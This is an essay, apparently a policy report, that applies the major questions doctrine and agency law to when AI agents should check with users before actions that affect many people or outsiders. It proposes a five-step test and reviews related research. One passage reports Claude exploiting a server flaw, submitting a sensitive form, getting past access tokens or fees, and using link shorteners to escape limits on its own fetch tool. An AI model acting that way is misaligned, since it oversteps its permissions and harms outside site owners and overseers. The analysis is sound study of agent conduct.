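A rule that the government loses whenever an action affects more than 20 million people would get six of the eight results right, missing the eviction case and the Oregon case. That is weak evidence for the rule, because it is easy to find a cutoff that fits eight cases this well when the results are already known. Depth does no better, since the government won one of the two vaccination cases and lost the other.

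The number of people affected probably predicts whether judges will call a question major better than it predicts who will win, as *King* and *Kovac* illustrate. How well the agency's action fits its usual work explains the two vaccination cases better than the number does, but fit is not an independent predictor, because judges assess it in the same opinion that decides the case.

The table also includes only disputes that someone thought worth taking to court. It leaves out the many broad rules that nobody challenges as major, such as those requiring fire exits, so it can't show how often broad actions exceed an agency's authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency issues 100 rules that affect many people and 900 that affect few, and that 5 of the broad rules and 9 of the narrow ones exceed its authority. A broad rule is then five times as likely as a narrow one to be unauthorized.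 But a judge who looked closely only at the broad rules would examine 95 lawful rules to find 5 unauthorized ones, and would miss the 9 unauthorized narrow rules.

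## Effects on people who gave no instructions

The number of people an action affects doesn't indicate whether any of them asked for it. An AI agent that cancels a dental appointment affects one patient, whether that patient is its user or an outsider. But only the user could have told the agent to cancel the appointment, and only the user can tell it to restore it. This difference hardly matters in a case about a federal rule, but it can matter more than the count for an agent that works for one person.

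### When an outsider is a surprise

A fact can be a sign of missing authority only if it turns up more often when authority is missing than when it is present. OSHA's whole job is to regulate other people's workplaces, so a judge learns nothing about its authority from the fact that a rule affects outsiders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of an agency's rules exceed its authority. All of those rules affect outsiders, and so do 99 percent of its lawful rules. Learning that a rule affects outsiders then raises the chance that it is unauthorized from 5 percent to 5.05 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of the actions a personal AI agent takes on inferred authority go too far. Of those, 40 percent affect an outsider, compared with 10 percent of the actions its user would approve. Learning that an action affects an outsider then raises the chance that it went too far from 5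 percent to about 17 percent.

That may be reason to ask the user, but hardly to refuse, since the user would have wanted about five in six of these actions. An agent relying on this sign would also miss the 60 percent of unauthorized actions that affect no outsiders.

How useful this sign is depends on the agent's job. An agent that answers a shop's customer email affects outsiders in almost every authorized task, so for that agent the sign is nearly as useless as it is for OSHA. An effect on an outsider is weak evidence if the task would ordinarily affect outsiders anyway, just as the number of people affected is weak evidence without knowing how many the task was expected to affect.

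The evidence comes from how rarely the user's instructions involve outsiders at all, and not from whether the outsiders object.

### One instruction, four actions

Suppose a company runs one AI agent that all 2,000 of its employees can instruct. A manager tells it to "clear my calendar for next week." Each action in the table arguably fits those words.

| What the agent does | Whom it mainly affects | Flagged by a head count? | Flagged by a check for outsiders? |
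|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes her private reminders, including one to renew her passport | The manager alone | No | No |
| Cancels her interview with a job applicant | One outsider | No | Yes |
| Cancels the staff training she was going to lead | 2,000 colleagues | Yes | No |
| Calls off the public conference she was going to chair | 2,000 outsiders | Yes | Yes |

The conference is the easy case, because a human assistant would look for someone else to chair, or at least call her, before telling 2,000 ticket holders to stay home.

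The training affects just as many people, but they are all principals of the same agent. The manager is one of 2,000 principals and was talking about her own week. She may have the power to cancel the training, but an instruction about her calendar is weak evidence that she meant to use it. The number of people affected is a warning sign here, even though none of them are outsiders.

Any of her colleagues can also tell the agent to restore the training, or ask the company to limit what one employee can change. The applicant can write back in protest, but the agent does not work for him. Outsiders therefore have a harder time correcting mistakes that harm them, which is a reason for care even if the manager is no less likely to have wanted the cancellation.

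She may well have wanted the interview called off, since it can't go ahead if she is ill, but it's unclear whether the agent should cancel or postpone it. Neither the number of people affected nor the effect on outsiders helps the agent decide whether to delete the passport reminder, although deleting it frees no time and could ruin a trip. The agent would have to notice that the deletion doesn't serve the purpose of the instruction.

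The same person can be an insider for some of an agent's actions and an outsider for others. An employee is an insider when the agent moves her meetings. But if the agent sees a hospital appointment in her calendar and mentions it to her manager, she is better treated as an outsider, because the agent has affected a part of her life that neither the manager nor the company controls.

It is also hard for an agent to avoid affecting outsiders. Booking a table affects a restaurant, and ordering a book affects a seller. These effects should be treated as weak evidence that the agent has exceeded its authority, because the business invites such requests and can decline them. Some users want effects that the outsider would refuse if asked. A tenant who tells an agent to dispute a rent increase intends to cost the landlord money, so the landlord's objection doesn't show that the agent has overstepped.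 An effect on an outsider is therefore a useful sign only when the task does not ordinarily involve it and the outsider has not invited it.

### Consequences for the principal

For centuries, courts have applied the private law of agency, which governs anyone who acts on another's behalf, to human agents with incomplete instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an influential summary of this law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars.

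Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to take actions "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives." What these include depends on what the agent reasonably understands when acting. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

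A driver hired to take a package across the country can buy gasoline on the principal's account. In another example from the casebook, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul in junior high school, slips a clause into the purchase agreement that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary purchase agreement but not this one, because no reasonable person would think that an instruction to buy books covers giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated. The example resembles a 2018 case in which a tax and estate lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

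In both examples the agent exceeds its authority although only the principal loses anything. A comment on section 2.02 makes the point more generally by identifying three kinds of act whose consequences should make an agent doubt its permission: crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence); acts with no prospect of economic advantage for the principal, such as gifts of the principal's property; and acts with major legal effects separate from the transaction the principal asked for. A crime or tort often injures an outsider, but the comment addresses the consequences for the principal.

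Other rules in the Restatement protect outsiders by holding the principal responsible, usually after the event. Under the rule on apparent authority, included in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent can bind the principal without actual permission if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority. Another rule makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. These rules do not narrow what the principal has allowed the agent to do.

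In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley explains all of agency law by the principle that someone who chooses to act through an agent takes the benefits of that choice and should also bear its foreseeable costs.

A loyal agent has an indirect reason to care about outsiders. If an action would injure a stranger and the principal would have to pay, the principal probably doesn't want it. Let L be the total harm to outsiders and q the fraction of it that the principal will bear through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. An agent that considers only its principal's interests will count the harm as qL. When a delivery driver hits a pedestrian, q may be close to 1. When an unwanted email wastes ten cents' worth of time for each of 40,000 subscribers, L is $4,000, but nobody will sue and q may be close to zero. The indirect reason is weakest for small, scattered or hidden harms, and an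 AI agent can cause many of those quickly.

The Restatement supports treating effects on outsiders as a sign that an agent lacks authority only where harm to an outsider is likely to cause problems for the principal. In other cases, any reason for the agent to hold back has to come from the outsider's own claims.

### Dangerous to whom

Gorsuch has used old agency cases to defend the major questions doctrine. *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Robe 2026), an article by a law student, collects more of these cases for the same purpose. Robe argues that several bodies of law followed the same rule, under which a principal had to grant the main powers expressly, but lesser powers could be implied if the agent needed them to carry out the main ones. Justice Joseph Story stated the rule in 1839 for formal documents such as powers of attorney. From the 1860s on, courts applied nearly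 the same words to cities, which they regarded as agents of the state.

Courts were stricter still about what they called dangerous powers. In 1815 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to infer that an agent with express power to buy and sell a company's goods could also let subagents issue promissory notes (written promises to pay), partly because such a power "may be dangerous." Later courts took much the same view of powers to borrow money, give away the principal's assets, and concede a lawsuit on the principal's behalf. In 1887 New York's highest court held that a power to issue notes could be inferred only if it was "practically indispensable" to the agent's duties, not merely useful.

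The danger in these cases was to the principal, who had to repay the loan and could be ruined if the agent borrowed too much. The number of people affected played no part. The outsider was the lender, who usually wanted the court to find that the agent had authority, since otherwise the lender might not get the money back. A court that put outsiders first would therefore often have inferred more power.

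It is in public law that Robe finds concern for the people affected. J. G. Sutherland's 1891 treatise on statutes set out a presumption that a legislature does not mean "to interfere with the liberty or rights of the citizen" through doubtful language. Sutherland added that courts should read a statute more strictly the graver its consequences. Story had earlier argued that judges should not read a general grant of legislative authority as including a power to take away property rights. These principles are closer to a rule about outsiders, but they concern how seriously a citizen is affected and apply equally to one citizen or a million.

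But citizens differ from ordinary outsiders. Robe relies on the idea, common among the American founders, that the people are the principal, Congress is their agent under the Constitution, and a government agency is a subagent. On that view, a power that endangers citizens endangers the agency's ultimate principal, and the public rule is the private rule applied to a longer chain. Some scholars object that the founders' talk of agents was mostly rhetoric. If Robe is right, though, these public-law principles lend little support to protecting people outside the chain, such as a shop's subscribers, who are not even indirectly its owner's principals.

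These rules are also difficult to apply to AI agents. Courts read powers of attorney strictly because people draft formal documents carefully and can be expected to include everything they intend. People don't take that care with "clear my calendar for next week," so the reason for reading strictly applies better to a company's written policy for its AI agent than to a request typed between meetings.

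### Permission that the user can't give

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency to software. His main example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. Drawing on the Restatement, Kolt concludes that the agent must reasonably infer what the user wants and must sometimes ask. He treats authority as something the principal and agent work out over time, and he suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more readily. He acknowledges that each question has a drawback, since people delegate to save effort.

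Kolt also discusses a problem that better inference would not solve. An agent might understand its user perfectly and make the $1 million by charging some customers unfair prices or stocking goods that do severe environmental damage. If the user approves, the agent has not exceeded its instructions. Kolt argues that loyalty to one person is too narrow a goal because it ignores harm to third parties and society. He wants developers to aim for agents that serve a wider range of interests, but he leaves open whose interests those are and how to settle conflicts among them.

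An effect on an outsider can therefore raise two questions. The first is whether the user wanted the effect, which the user can answer. The second is whether the user is entitled to allow it, and the user's word may not be enough to establish that. If the manager confirms that she wants the interview canceled, her confirmation is enough, because interviewers may cancel interviews. But she can't authorize the agent to read the applicant's private messages first, however clearly she tells it to, because the messages are not hers.

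The major questions doctrine has no close counterpart to this second question. Clear authorization from Congress ends the inquiry under the doctrine, and a citizen who still objects has to argue that the statute itself violates the Constitution. For an AI agent, ordinary law sets some of the limits on what a user can authorize. Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would bind a human in their position, whether or not those rules formally apply to software. Such a system would refuse to make fraudulent claims about a product even if its user clearly asked it to. They describe legal compliance as a minimum, and they note that the law that applies may depend on where the affected people are, which an agent dealing with strangers online may not know.

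### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and guides their training, explicitly separates insiders from outsiders. The insiders are Claude's principals, those "whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and on whose behalf it acts. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. The document distinguishes principals from people "whose interests Claude should give weight to," such as third parties in a conversation.

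Non-principals include other humans, other AI agents, and material such as web pages and shared documents. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email, not as orders. For the same reason, the job applicant can't get his interview restored just by telling the manager's agent to do it, but the agent should still take him into account. In a negotiation, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests.

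Claude's standard for reading instructions is close to the Restatement's. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally," and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug would want to hear about others, but Claude need not fix them. Both examples concern the principal's own work, and an agent could get either wrong without affecting anyone else.

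Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview," a phrase that limits what users can decide. The manager's purview covers her reminders but not the applicant's messages. Under the constitution, Claude should also give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be, which resembles Sutherland's advice to read a statute more strictly as its consequences become graver. The constitution's factors for weighing a possible harm include its severity, its reversibility, how many people it would affect and whether those people consented. The number of people and their consent are listed separately, with no formula for combining them.

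Anthropic does not want this concern for others to make its models too cautious, and says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe.'" An agent that stopped to ask whenever a stranger might notice its work would be too cautious by this standard.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* instruct models to minimize unexpected side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to tell the user about any that occur. When an action might fall outside what the user intended, the model should generally find another way or confirm first, while avoiding needless questions. For highly autonomous work, the user and the model should agree in advance on a scope that includes acceptable side effects, such as spending and communications with third parties.

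Anthropic's distinction sorts people by their role, while OpenAI's rule sorts consequences by whether the user expected them. Deleting the passport reminder is an unexpected and perhaps irreversible side effect, so OpenAI's rule applies directly. Anthropic's distinction between principals and non-principals does not help there, because the deletion affects only a principal. The distinction is more relevant if the manager asks for the applicant's private messages. Reading them is then part of the task rather than a side effect, and the model needs some account of what she may decide for other people. OpenAI's separate rules against harmful and illegal conduct could supply one, so this comparison covers only part of what each company's document requires.

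Written rules also don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, but warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to that vision. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

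### Few people, all of them outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four categories of behavior in which Claude fell short. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It used link-shortening services to escape limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

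Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. To see how the two signs apply to a sensitive form, suppose an AI agent in a test submits a false crime tip through a police website.

An agent that paused only before affecting a hundred people, or even ten, would send the tip, because it would probably take up a little time for a few people at most. But everyone the tip could affect is an outsider. The police, the victims and anyone the tip might lead detectives to suspect have not asked to take part in a test of an AI model.

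An agent browsing the live internet uses outsiders' websites all the time, so contact with an outsider isn't enough to single out the tip. Reading a public page changes almost nothing for its owner, whereas a person may act on a submitted form. The police opened the site to the public only for tips that people believe to be true. Testing a model doesn't ordinarily require telling the police anything, so by the reasoning about surprising outsiders, this effect should count heavily as a sign that the agent exceeded its authority.

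Anthropic's other categories fit less neatly. Running commands on someone else's server and getting past a fee both affect an outsider who has not invited it, as the agent can tell from the fee or token. The outsider hardly matters in the case of the link-shortening services, which exist to shorten links for anyone. Claude evaded a limit on its own tool there, and that limit was better evidence of missing permission than the number of people affected or their status. Explicit restrictions usually are better evidence, so number and status are most useful as signs where nobody thought to write a restriction.

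Anthropic's report can't show how reliable the sign is, because the company was looking for unintended actions and described those it found. It has no count of the times Claude affected outsiders with full permission. The company also judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. If using the sign stopped a false tip but also interrupted thousands of harmless form submissions, it could burden users more than it protected outsiders.

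Developers can also run tests on simulated websites instead of the live internet, which protects outsiders even if the model fails to recognize them. This would not work for a user who wants a flight booked, because the booking must reach the real airline, which is also an outsider.

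## How an AI agent could use reach to decide when to ask

Testing an agent on simulated websites protects outsiders only until people start using it for real tasks. The agent then has to decide as it works whether an effect on other people is a reason to stop. The major questions doctrine suggests one way to decide. The agent can compare the size of the action with what the instruction would ordinarily involve, and ask for clear permission when the action is much larger.

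### Existing proposals

Most writing that mentions both the doctrine and AI is about government agencies' authority to regulate AI, not the authority of AI agents. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine could obstruct government action on AI, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers it one of the legal constraints on licensing AI models.

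Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, comes closer. Caputo asks which decisions about governing AI people could safely delegate to AI systems and, drawing partly on the major questions doctrine, suggests that people may need to limit what they delegate. For example, humans might have to set critical risk thresholds themselves or closely supervise an AI that sets them. An AI might also decide how a company divides its budget for testing the safety of its systems, but it would have to explain its choices and get human approval for "huge shifts." Caputo singles out decisions by their importance, not by the number of people they affect, and the AI in these examples is making policy rather than carrying out a user's tasks.

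Other research has made part of the connection between the major questions doctrine and AI agents. *The President as Agent* (Collins, 2026) interprets the doctrine as a limit on the president acting as Congress's agent, which ties it to private agency law but not to software. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models twelve strategies that lawyers use to interpret statutes, but the major questions doctrine was not among them.

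There seems to be no published proposal for an AI agent to treat wide reach as a sign that it lacks permission. The test below therefore extends the legal idea, and it still needs testing. It treats reach as evidence, not as an automatic trigger, much as Justice Barrett treats the size of a claimed power.

### A test in five steps

1. State the expected reach. Before planning anything, the agent writes down whom the instruction would ordinarily affect, and how many people that is.
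2. Estimate the reach of the planned action. The agent uses a high-end figure, one that it expects the true number to exceed only one time in twenty.
3. Mark the outsiders. The agent separates those whom the task ordinarily affects, or who have invited the effect, from those who would be surprised by it.
4. Weigh depth and reversibility. The agent considers how much the worst-affected person could lose, including the user, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
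5. Act, narrow the action, or ask. The agent acts if nothing stands out. If something does, it looks for a smaller action that still does what the user wanted, and it asks if there isn't one.

The expected reach comes first because a convenient tool can make a broad action seem normal. An "all subscribers" button in a mailing program is not evidence that the owner meant to include all subscribers. The agent should still use what it finds in the shop's records. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook, a reasonable interpretation takes account of "circumstances of which the agent has notice," even if the principal didn't mention them.

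An agent uses the high-end figure to account for rare but very broad outcomes. Suppose an action has a 90 percent chance of affecting 20 people and a 10 percent chance of affecting 5,000. The average is 518, but an agent that considered only the most likely number, 20, would overlook the chance of affecting thousands.

The agent should look at both the ratio and the difference between the expected and the planned reach. A large ratio is evidence that the owner did not have the action in mind, and the difference is the number of extra people a mistake would affect. Writing to four people instead of one gives a ratio of four but adds only three people, which is hardly worth asking about. Sending the monthly newsletter to 40,000 subscribers gives a ratio of one, because the owner asked the agent to send it to all of them.

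Depth has to include losses to the user, since an agent can make a serious mistake without affecting anyone else. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats an example in which someone tells an AI agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a ticket to Japan. The expected and actual reach are both one person. The airline is an outsider, but it sells the ticket willingly, so the only sign that the agent should have asked is the size of the bill.

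The number of people that makes it worth asking varies by task. Suppose that asking costs the owner a dollar's worth of time and that the agent is 95 percent sure it has permission. Comparing the cost of asking with the expected loss from a mistake, as before, shows that asking is worthwhile if more than 200 extra people could each lose ten cents, or if even one could lose $50.

### Twelve customers and 40,000 subscribers

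A shop owner writes to an AI agent, "Tell customers about the delayed order." A supplier's shipment is late, and the shop's records show that 12 customers are waiting for goods from it. The agent can also use the shop's mailing list of 40,000 addresses. Everyone on the list has bought something from the shop, so emailing the whole list would fit the owner's words.

The expected reach is 12, because the delay affects only 12 people. The high-end reach of an email to the list is 40,000, more than 3,300 times as many. Even if only a quarter of subscribers opened the email, it would reach 10,000 people.

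All of the subscribers are outsiders, but that alone is a weak sign that the agent would exceed its authority, because the owner asked it to contact outsiders. A stronger sign is that only the 12 gave the shop their addresses partly to hear about their orders, and the other 39,988 have no reason to expect this message. Most would lose a few seconds, but some would wonder whether their own orders were late. If one in 200 wrote to ask, the owner would have to answer about 200 messages. The agent could not recall the email, and a correction would mean writing to all 40,000 again.

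The agent should therefore write only to the 12. It doesn't need to ask first, because this smaller action does everything the instruction requires. The table compares this plan with three others.

| Planned action | High-end reach | Unexpected outsiders | Depth and reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the 12 customers separately | 12 | 0 | Slight, and a second email can correct a mistake | Act |
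| Email the whole list | 40,000 | 39,988 | Slight for most people, but irreversible | Narrow to the 12 |
| Email the 12 together, with all addresses visible | 12 | 0 | Permanently reveals each address to 11 strangers | Narrow to separate emails |
| Cancel and refund the 12 orders | 12 | 0 | Customers may lose goods they still want | Ask |

Counting the people affected flags only the email to the whole list. It misses the refund, which affects the same 12 customers as the plan the agent should carry out. Those customers are the right people to contact, but the owner asked the agent only to tell them something, not to end their purchases.

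The agent may also not know exactly who is affected. Suppose the late shipment contains mugs, 60 customers have ordered mugs, and the records don't show whose mugs are in it. The agent can reasonably tell all 60 that their order may be late without asking first. The message would reach five times as many people as the delay will affect, but each recipient has some reason to want the news.

Now suppose the shipment holds up 3,000 orders. An email to 3,000 people would suit the purpose of the instruction, much as the dissenters in the OSHA case thought a broad rule suited a broad crisis. But the owner wrote about "the delayed order" and may not know how large the problem is. An owner who knew might switch suppliers or offer discounts before writing to anyone. The agent should report the number and ask, because even though it read its instructions correctly, it has learned something that could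 change what the owner wants.

### Training objectives that count losses to others

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on a related problem before language models could act as agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If the reward covers only fetching coffee, the agent is not penalized for breaking a vase in its path. The designer left the vase out of the reward, as the shop's owner left something out of the instruction.

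One early remedy, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) writes the penalty as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still achieve goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Both sums run over all the goals. The penalty discourages an agent from gathering power, because gains in ability count as well as losses. But it measures only changes in the agent's own abilities, not other people's. Emailing 40,000 people might leave the agent's abilities almost unchanged and so incur only a very small penalty.

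Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned to the abilities and welfare of others. During a task, their agent receives only its own reward, α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′). In the step that ends the task, it receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, a, s′ | The situation before the action, the action, and the situation after it |
| r₁(s, a, s′) | The reward for the agent's own task |
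| V(s′) | How well someone else can expect to do from the situation the agent leaves behind |
| P(V) | The probability that V correctly describes what others want and can do |
| Σ | The sum over all the possibilities for V |
| γ | A discount that makes later rewards count for less |
| α₁, α₂ | "Caring coefficients," the weights on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's prospects |

If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. It doesn't need to know who the others are, because P(V) can represent uncertainty over many possibilities.

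If each V in this formula belongs to a different person and all are equally likely, the last term is an average, because the probabilities add up to 1. An action that takes one point from every member of a group lowers that average by one point, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that adds up the results for separate people, each with a caring coefficient. In that version, every additional person harmed increases the total loss.

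They also tried two other ways of combining people's prospects. One replaces the average with the lowest V(s′), so that only the person who would do worst matters. The other caps each V(s′) at V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. With the average, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. With the cap, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. The three rules roughly reflect concern for the number of people, for depth, and for not making anyone worse off.

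In another experiment, two agents in a simulated workshop each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. Each agent lost a point for every step. Because the agents worked at the same time, the researchers gave the first agent a share α₂ of the second agent's reward instead of using the second agent's future prospects.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
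|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave very little weight (α₂) to the second agent's score, it left with the key, and the second could not finish. The first agent lost one point by putting the key back but spared the second a loss of 90, so returning it was worthwhile once 90α₂ exceeded 1. A small weight above that threshold therefore prevented nearly all of the avoidable loss. When α₂ was greater than 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved eight points from the first to the second without improving the total.

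An agent can also exceed its authority by giving too much weight to an outsider's interests. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent and a man called Bob who both want to reach an exit. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. An agent that ignores her loss walks through the garden, and one that weights her loss equally with its own goes around. An agent that multiplies her loss by ten gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps Bob out too, so he has to take the long way. Nobody asked for the fence, but the agent builds it because preventing Alice's loss is worth 200 points in its calculation.

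The penalty depends on the choice of baseline too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also penalizes only harmful changes, but it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment rather than with the starting situation. Doing nothing is therefore never penalized. In the shop example, an agent that told none of the 12 customers about the delay would count as having caused no side effects, although it would have failed at its task.

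These objectives treat losses to other people much as the five-step test does, but they don't account for permission. If a tenant told an agent using one of them to dispute a rent increase, the agent would count the landlord's loss even though the tenant clearly wanted that result. The objectives also don't include asking as an option. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that they did not work out how to obtain realistic probabilities for what others want, and that they had no general way to compare gains and losses between people who measure them on different scales.

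### What experiments have measured

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often helping one person reduces another's control over events. They simulated a grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's control and gave it no reason to protect the bystander's.

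They defined control as the amount of information that someone's actions carry about what happens next. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever she does, she has none. The harm to her is

D = J(reference) − J(trained),

where J is her control added up over the whole run. The reference is an assistant without the trained one's bias toward the user, such as one that moves at random. A positive D means that the trained assistant left her with less control.

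This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate changed sharply when the researchers gave the assistant a different objective in the same layouts, so crowded surroundings alone don't explain the result. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. A real assistant could do something similar by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet.

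The experiment shows that an assistant can routinely harm outsiders without anyone intending it. The percentages do not show how often commercial AI agents harm bystanders, because the assistants were not language models and could not ask anyone for permission, and the definition counts any loss of control, however small, as harm. Each environment also had only one bystander, so the experiment can't show whether harm rises with the number of people.

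A study by He and colleagues tested language models as interpreters of rules, not as agents. The models judged whether chatbot responses complied with rules adapted from principles Anthropic had published. For one model, the researchers scored how much the judgments varied when they changed the interpretive strategy, with zero meaning that every strategy gave the same answer. The score was 0.536 for a rule about minimizing existential risks, but only 0.029 for one about equality and discrimination. A model's judgment of what a vague rule requires can depend heavily on how someone tells it to interpret the rule.

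Neither study measured whether a language-model agent stops before a broad or irreversible action. A direct test could give an agent the instruction about the delayed order many times, varying how long the list is, how the customers on it are connected to the delay, and whether the action can be undone. The test would also need tasks that are meant to reach many people, such as the newsletter, to show whether the agent asks when it doesn't need to.

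Both error rates matter because most tasks are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 planned actions would exceed the agent's authority, and that the agent asks before 90 percent of those but also before 20 percent of the other 95. It would ask 4.5 useful questions and 19 needless ones. If the developer reported only the 90 percent, the agent would look much better than its user would find it.

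### When the reach is unknown

An agent often can't tell how many people an action will affect. If it changes software that other programs depend on, it may not know who uses those programs. A public post could reach 50 people or, if a celebrity shares it, 5 million.

For this reason, the high-end figure should be one that posts occasionally exceed, not the largest number imaginable. If the shop's posts usually reach 50 people and one in twenty reaches more than 400, the agent should use 400. If it used 5 million, it would have to ask before every post, and the figure would no longer help it tell a routine announcement from a reckless one. Using 400 means the agent will sometimes badly underestimate a post's reach, so it should use a higher figure when the effect on each person is grave.

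The agent can also reduce its uncertainty about reach before it acts. It can search for programs that depend on the software it plans to change, or test the change on a copy first. If it must write to many people, it can start with a few and see how they respond. These steps take time, but they don't interrupt the user. If the agent still doesn't know the reach after taking them, and the possible harm is still large, that uncertainty is itself a reason to ask.

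### A large action in small pieces

An agent that checks each action separately could email the entire list without noticing that it had contacted more people than the owner intended. If it sent the 4,000 messages to ten people each, every message would reach fewer people than the 12 the owner had in mind. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade the test, since many email services limit the number of recipients per message.

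The agent should instead count everyone it has affected or still plans to affect during the task. It should count people rather than messages, so five updates to the same 12 customers still have a reach of 12, even if the repetition annoys them. In *Position*, Osogami (2025) argues on similar grounds that regulators should judge AI agents by the sequence of actions they take. The paper is about human extinction, but one of its arguments also applies here. Impact measures require someone to observe the state of the world, whereas an agent's own actions are easier to follow. For example, the shop's agent can record whom it emailed, even if it never learns who read the emails.

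A running total of people affected is hard to use for agents with permanent jobs. An agent that answers 110 customers a day will have written to about 40,000 people within a year without doing anything unusual, so its expected reach must grow with the time it has been working. A sudden jump from 110 people to 5,000 in a day would still stand out.

The total also has to cover every copy of the agent that works on the task. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent may be many instances using several models. If 40 copies each write to 1,000 subscribers, none of them will see that the shop has contacted its whole list unless they share a record. The software that sends the emails is a good place to keep that record, since every copy has to use it.

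### Approval without reading

Asking doesn't help if the user approves every request without reading it. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that many systems ask for approval at the wrong level. Users confirm single operations, such as running a command, but the harm comes from the overall result. A user who sees a request to run a mailing script can't tell whether it will write to 12 people or 40,000.

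A better question would be, "Only 12 customers are waiting for this order. Do you want me to email all 40,000 subscribers?" The law of agency supports giving the owner those numbers. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want or that are material to its duties.

The number of questions matters as well as their wording, because an agent that asks more often can protect its owner less. Suppose the owner reads every request when the agent asks twice a day, but only one in ten when it asks 50 times. If one request each day concerns a serious mistake, the owner catches it every time in the first case and a tenth of the time in the second. This is another reason to narrow an action, when possible, before asking about it.

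Approval of a request that the owner clearly did not read is also weak evidence of permission. If the owner has approved 30 requests, each within a second of receiving it, a reasonable assistant would take that into account. The agent could hold back the few actions that are both broad and irreversible and raise them separately. Mailing software can add protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, for instance by making the owner type the number of recipients before any email to more than 500 people. Some owners will type the number without thinking, but they can hardly avoid seeing it.

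### One habit in ten million accounts

A company might run 10 million people's personal agents on a single model. A habit of interpretation that does little harm in any one account could then affect millions of people.

Suppose the model tends to read "tell people" as "tell everyone in the address book." In a given month, one account holder in a thousand gives an instruction that triggers the mistake, and the average address book has 300 entries. The reach of each act is 300 people. The reach of the policy, meaning everyone affected by all the acts that the same habit produces, is up to

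10,000,000 × 0.001 × 300 = 3,000,000 people,

or somewhat fewer if the address books overlap. Ten thousand human assistants given such instructions would make different mistakes, and many would make none. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake together.

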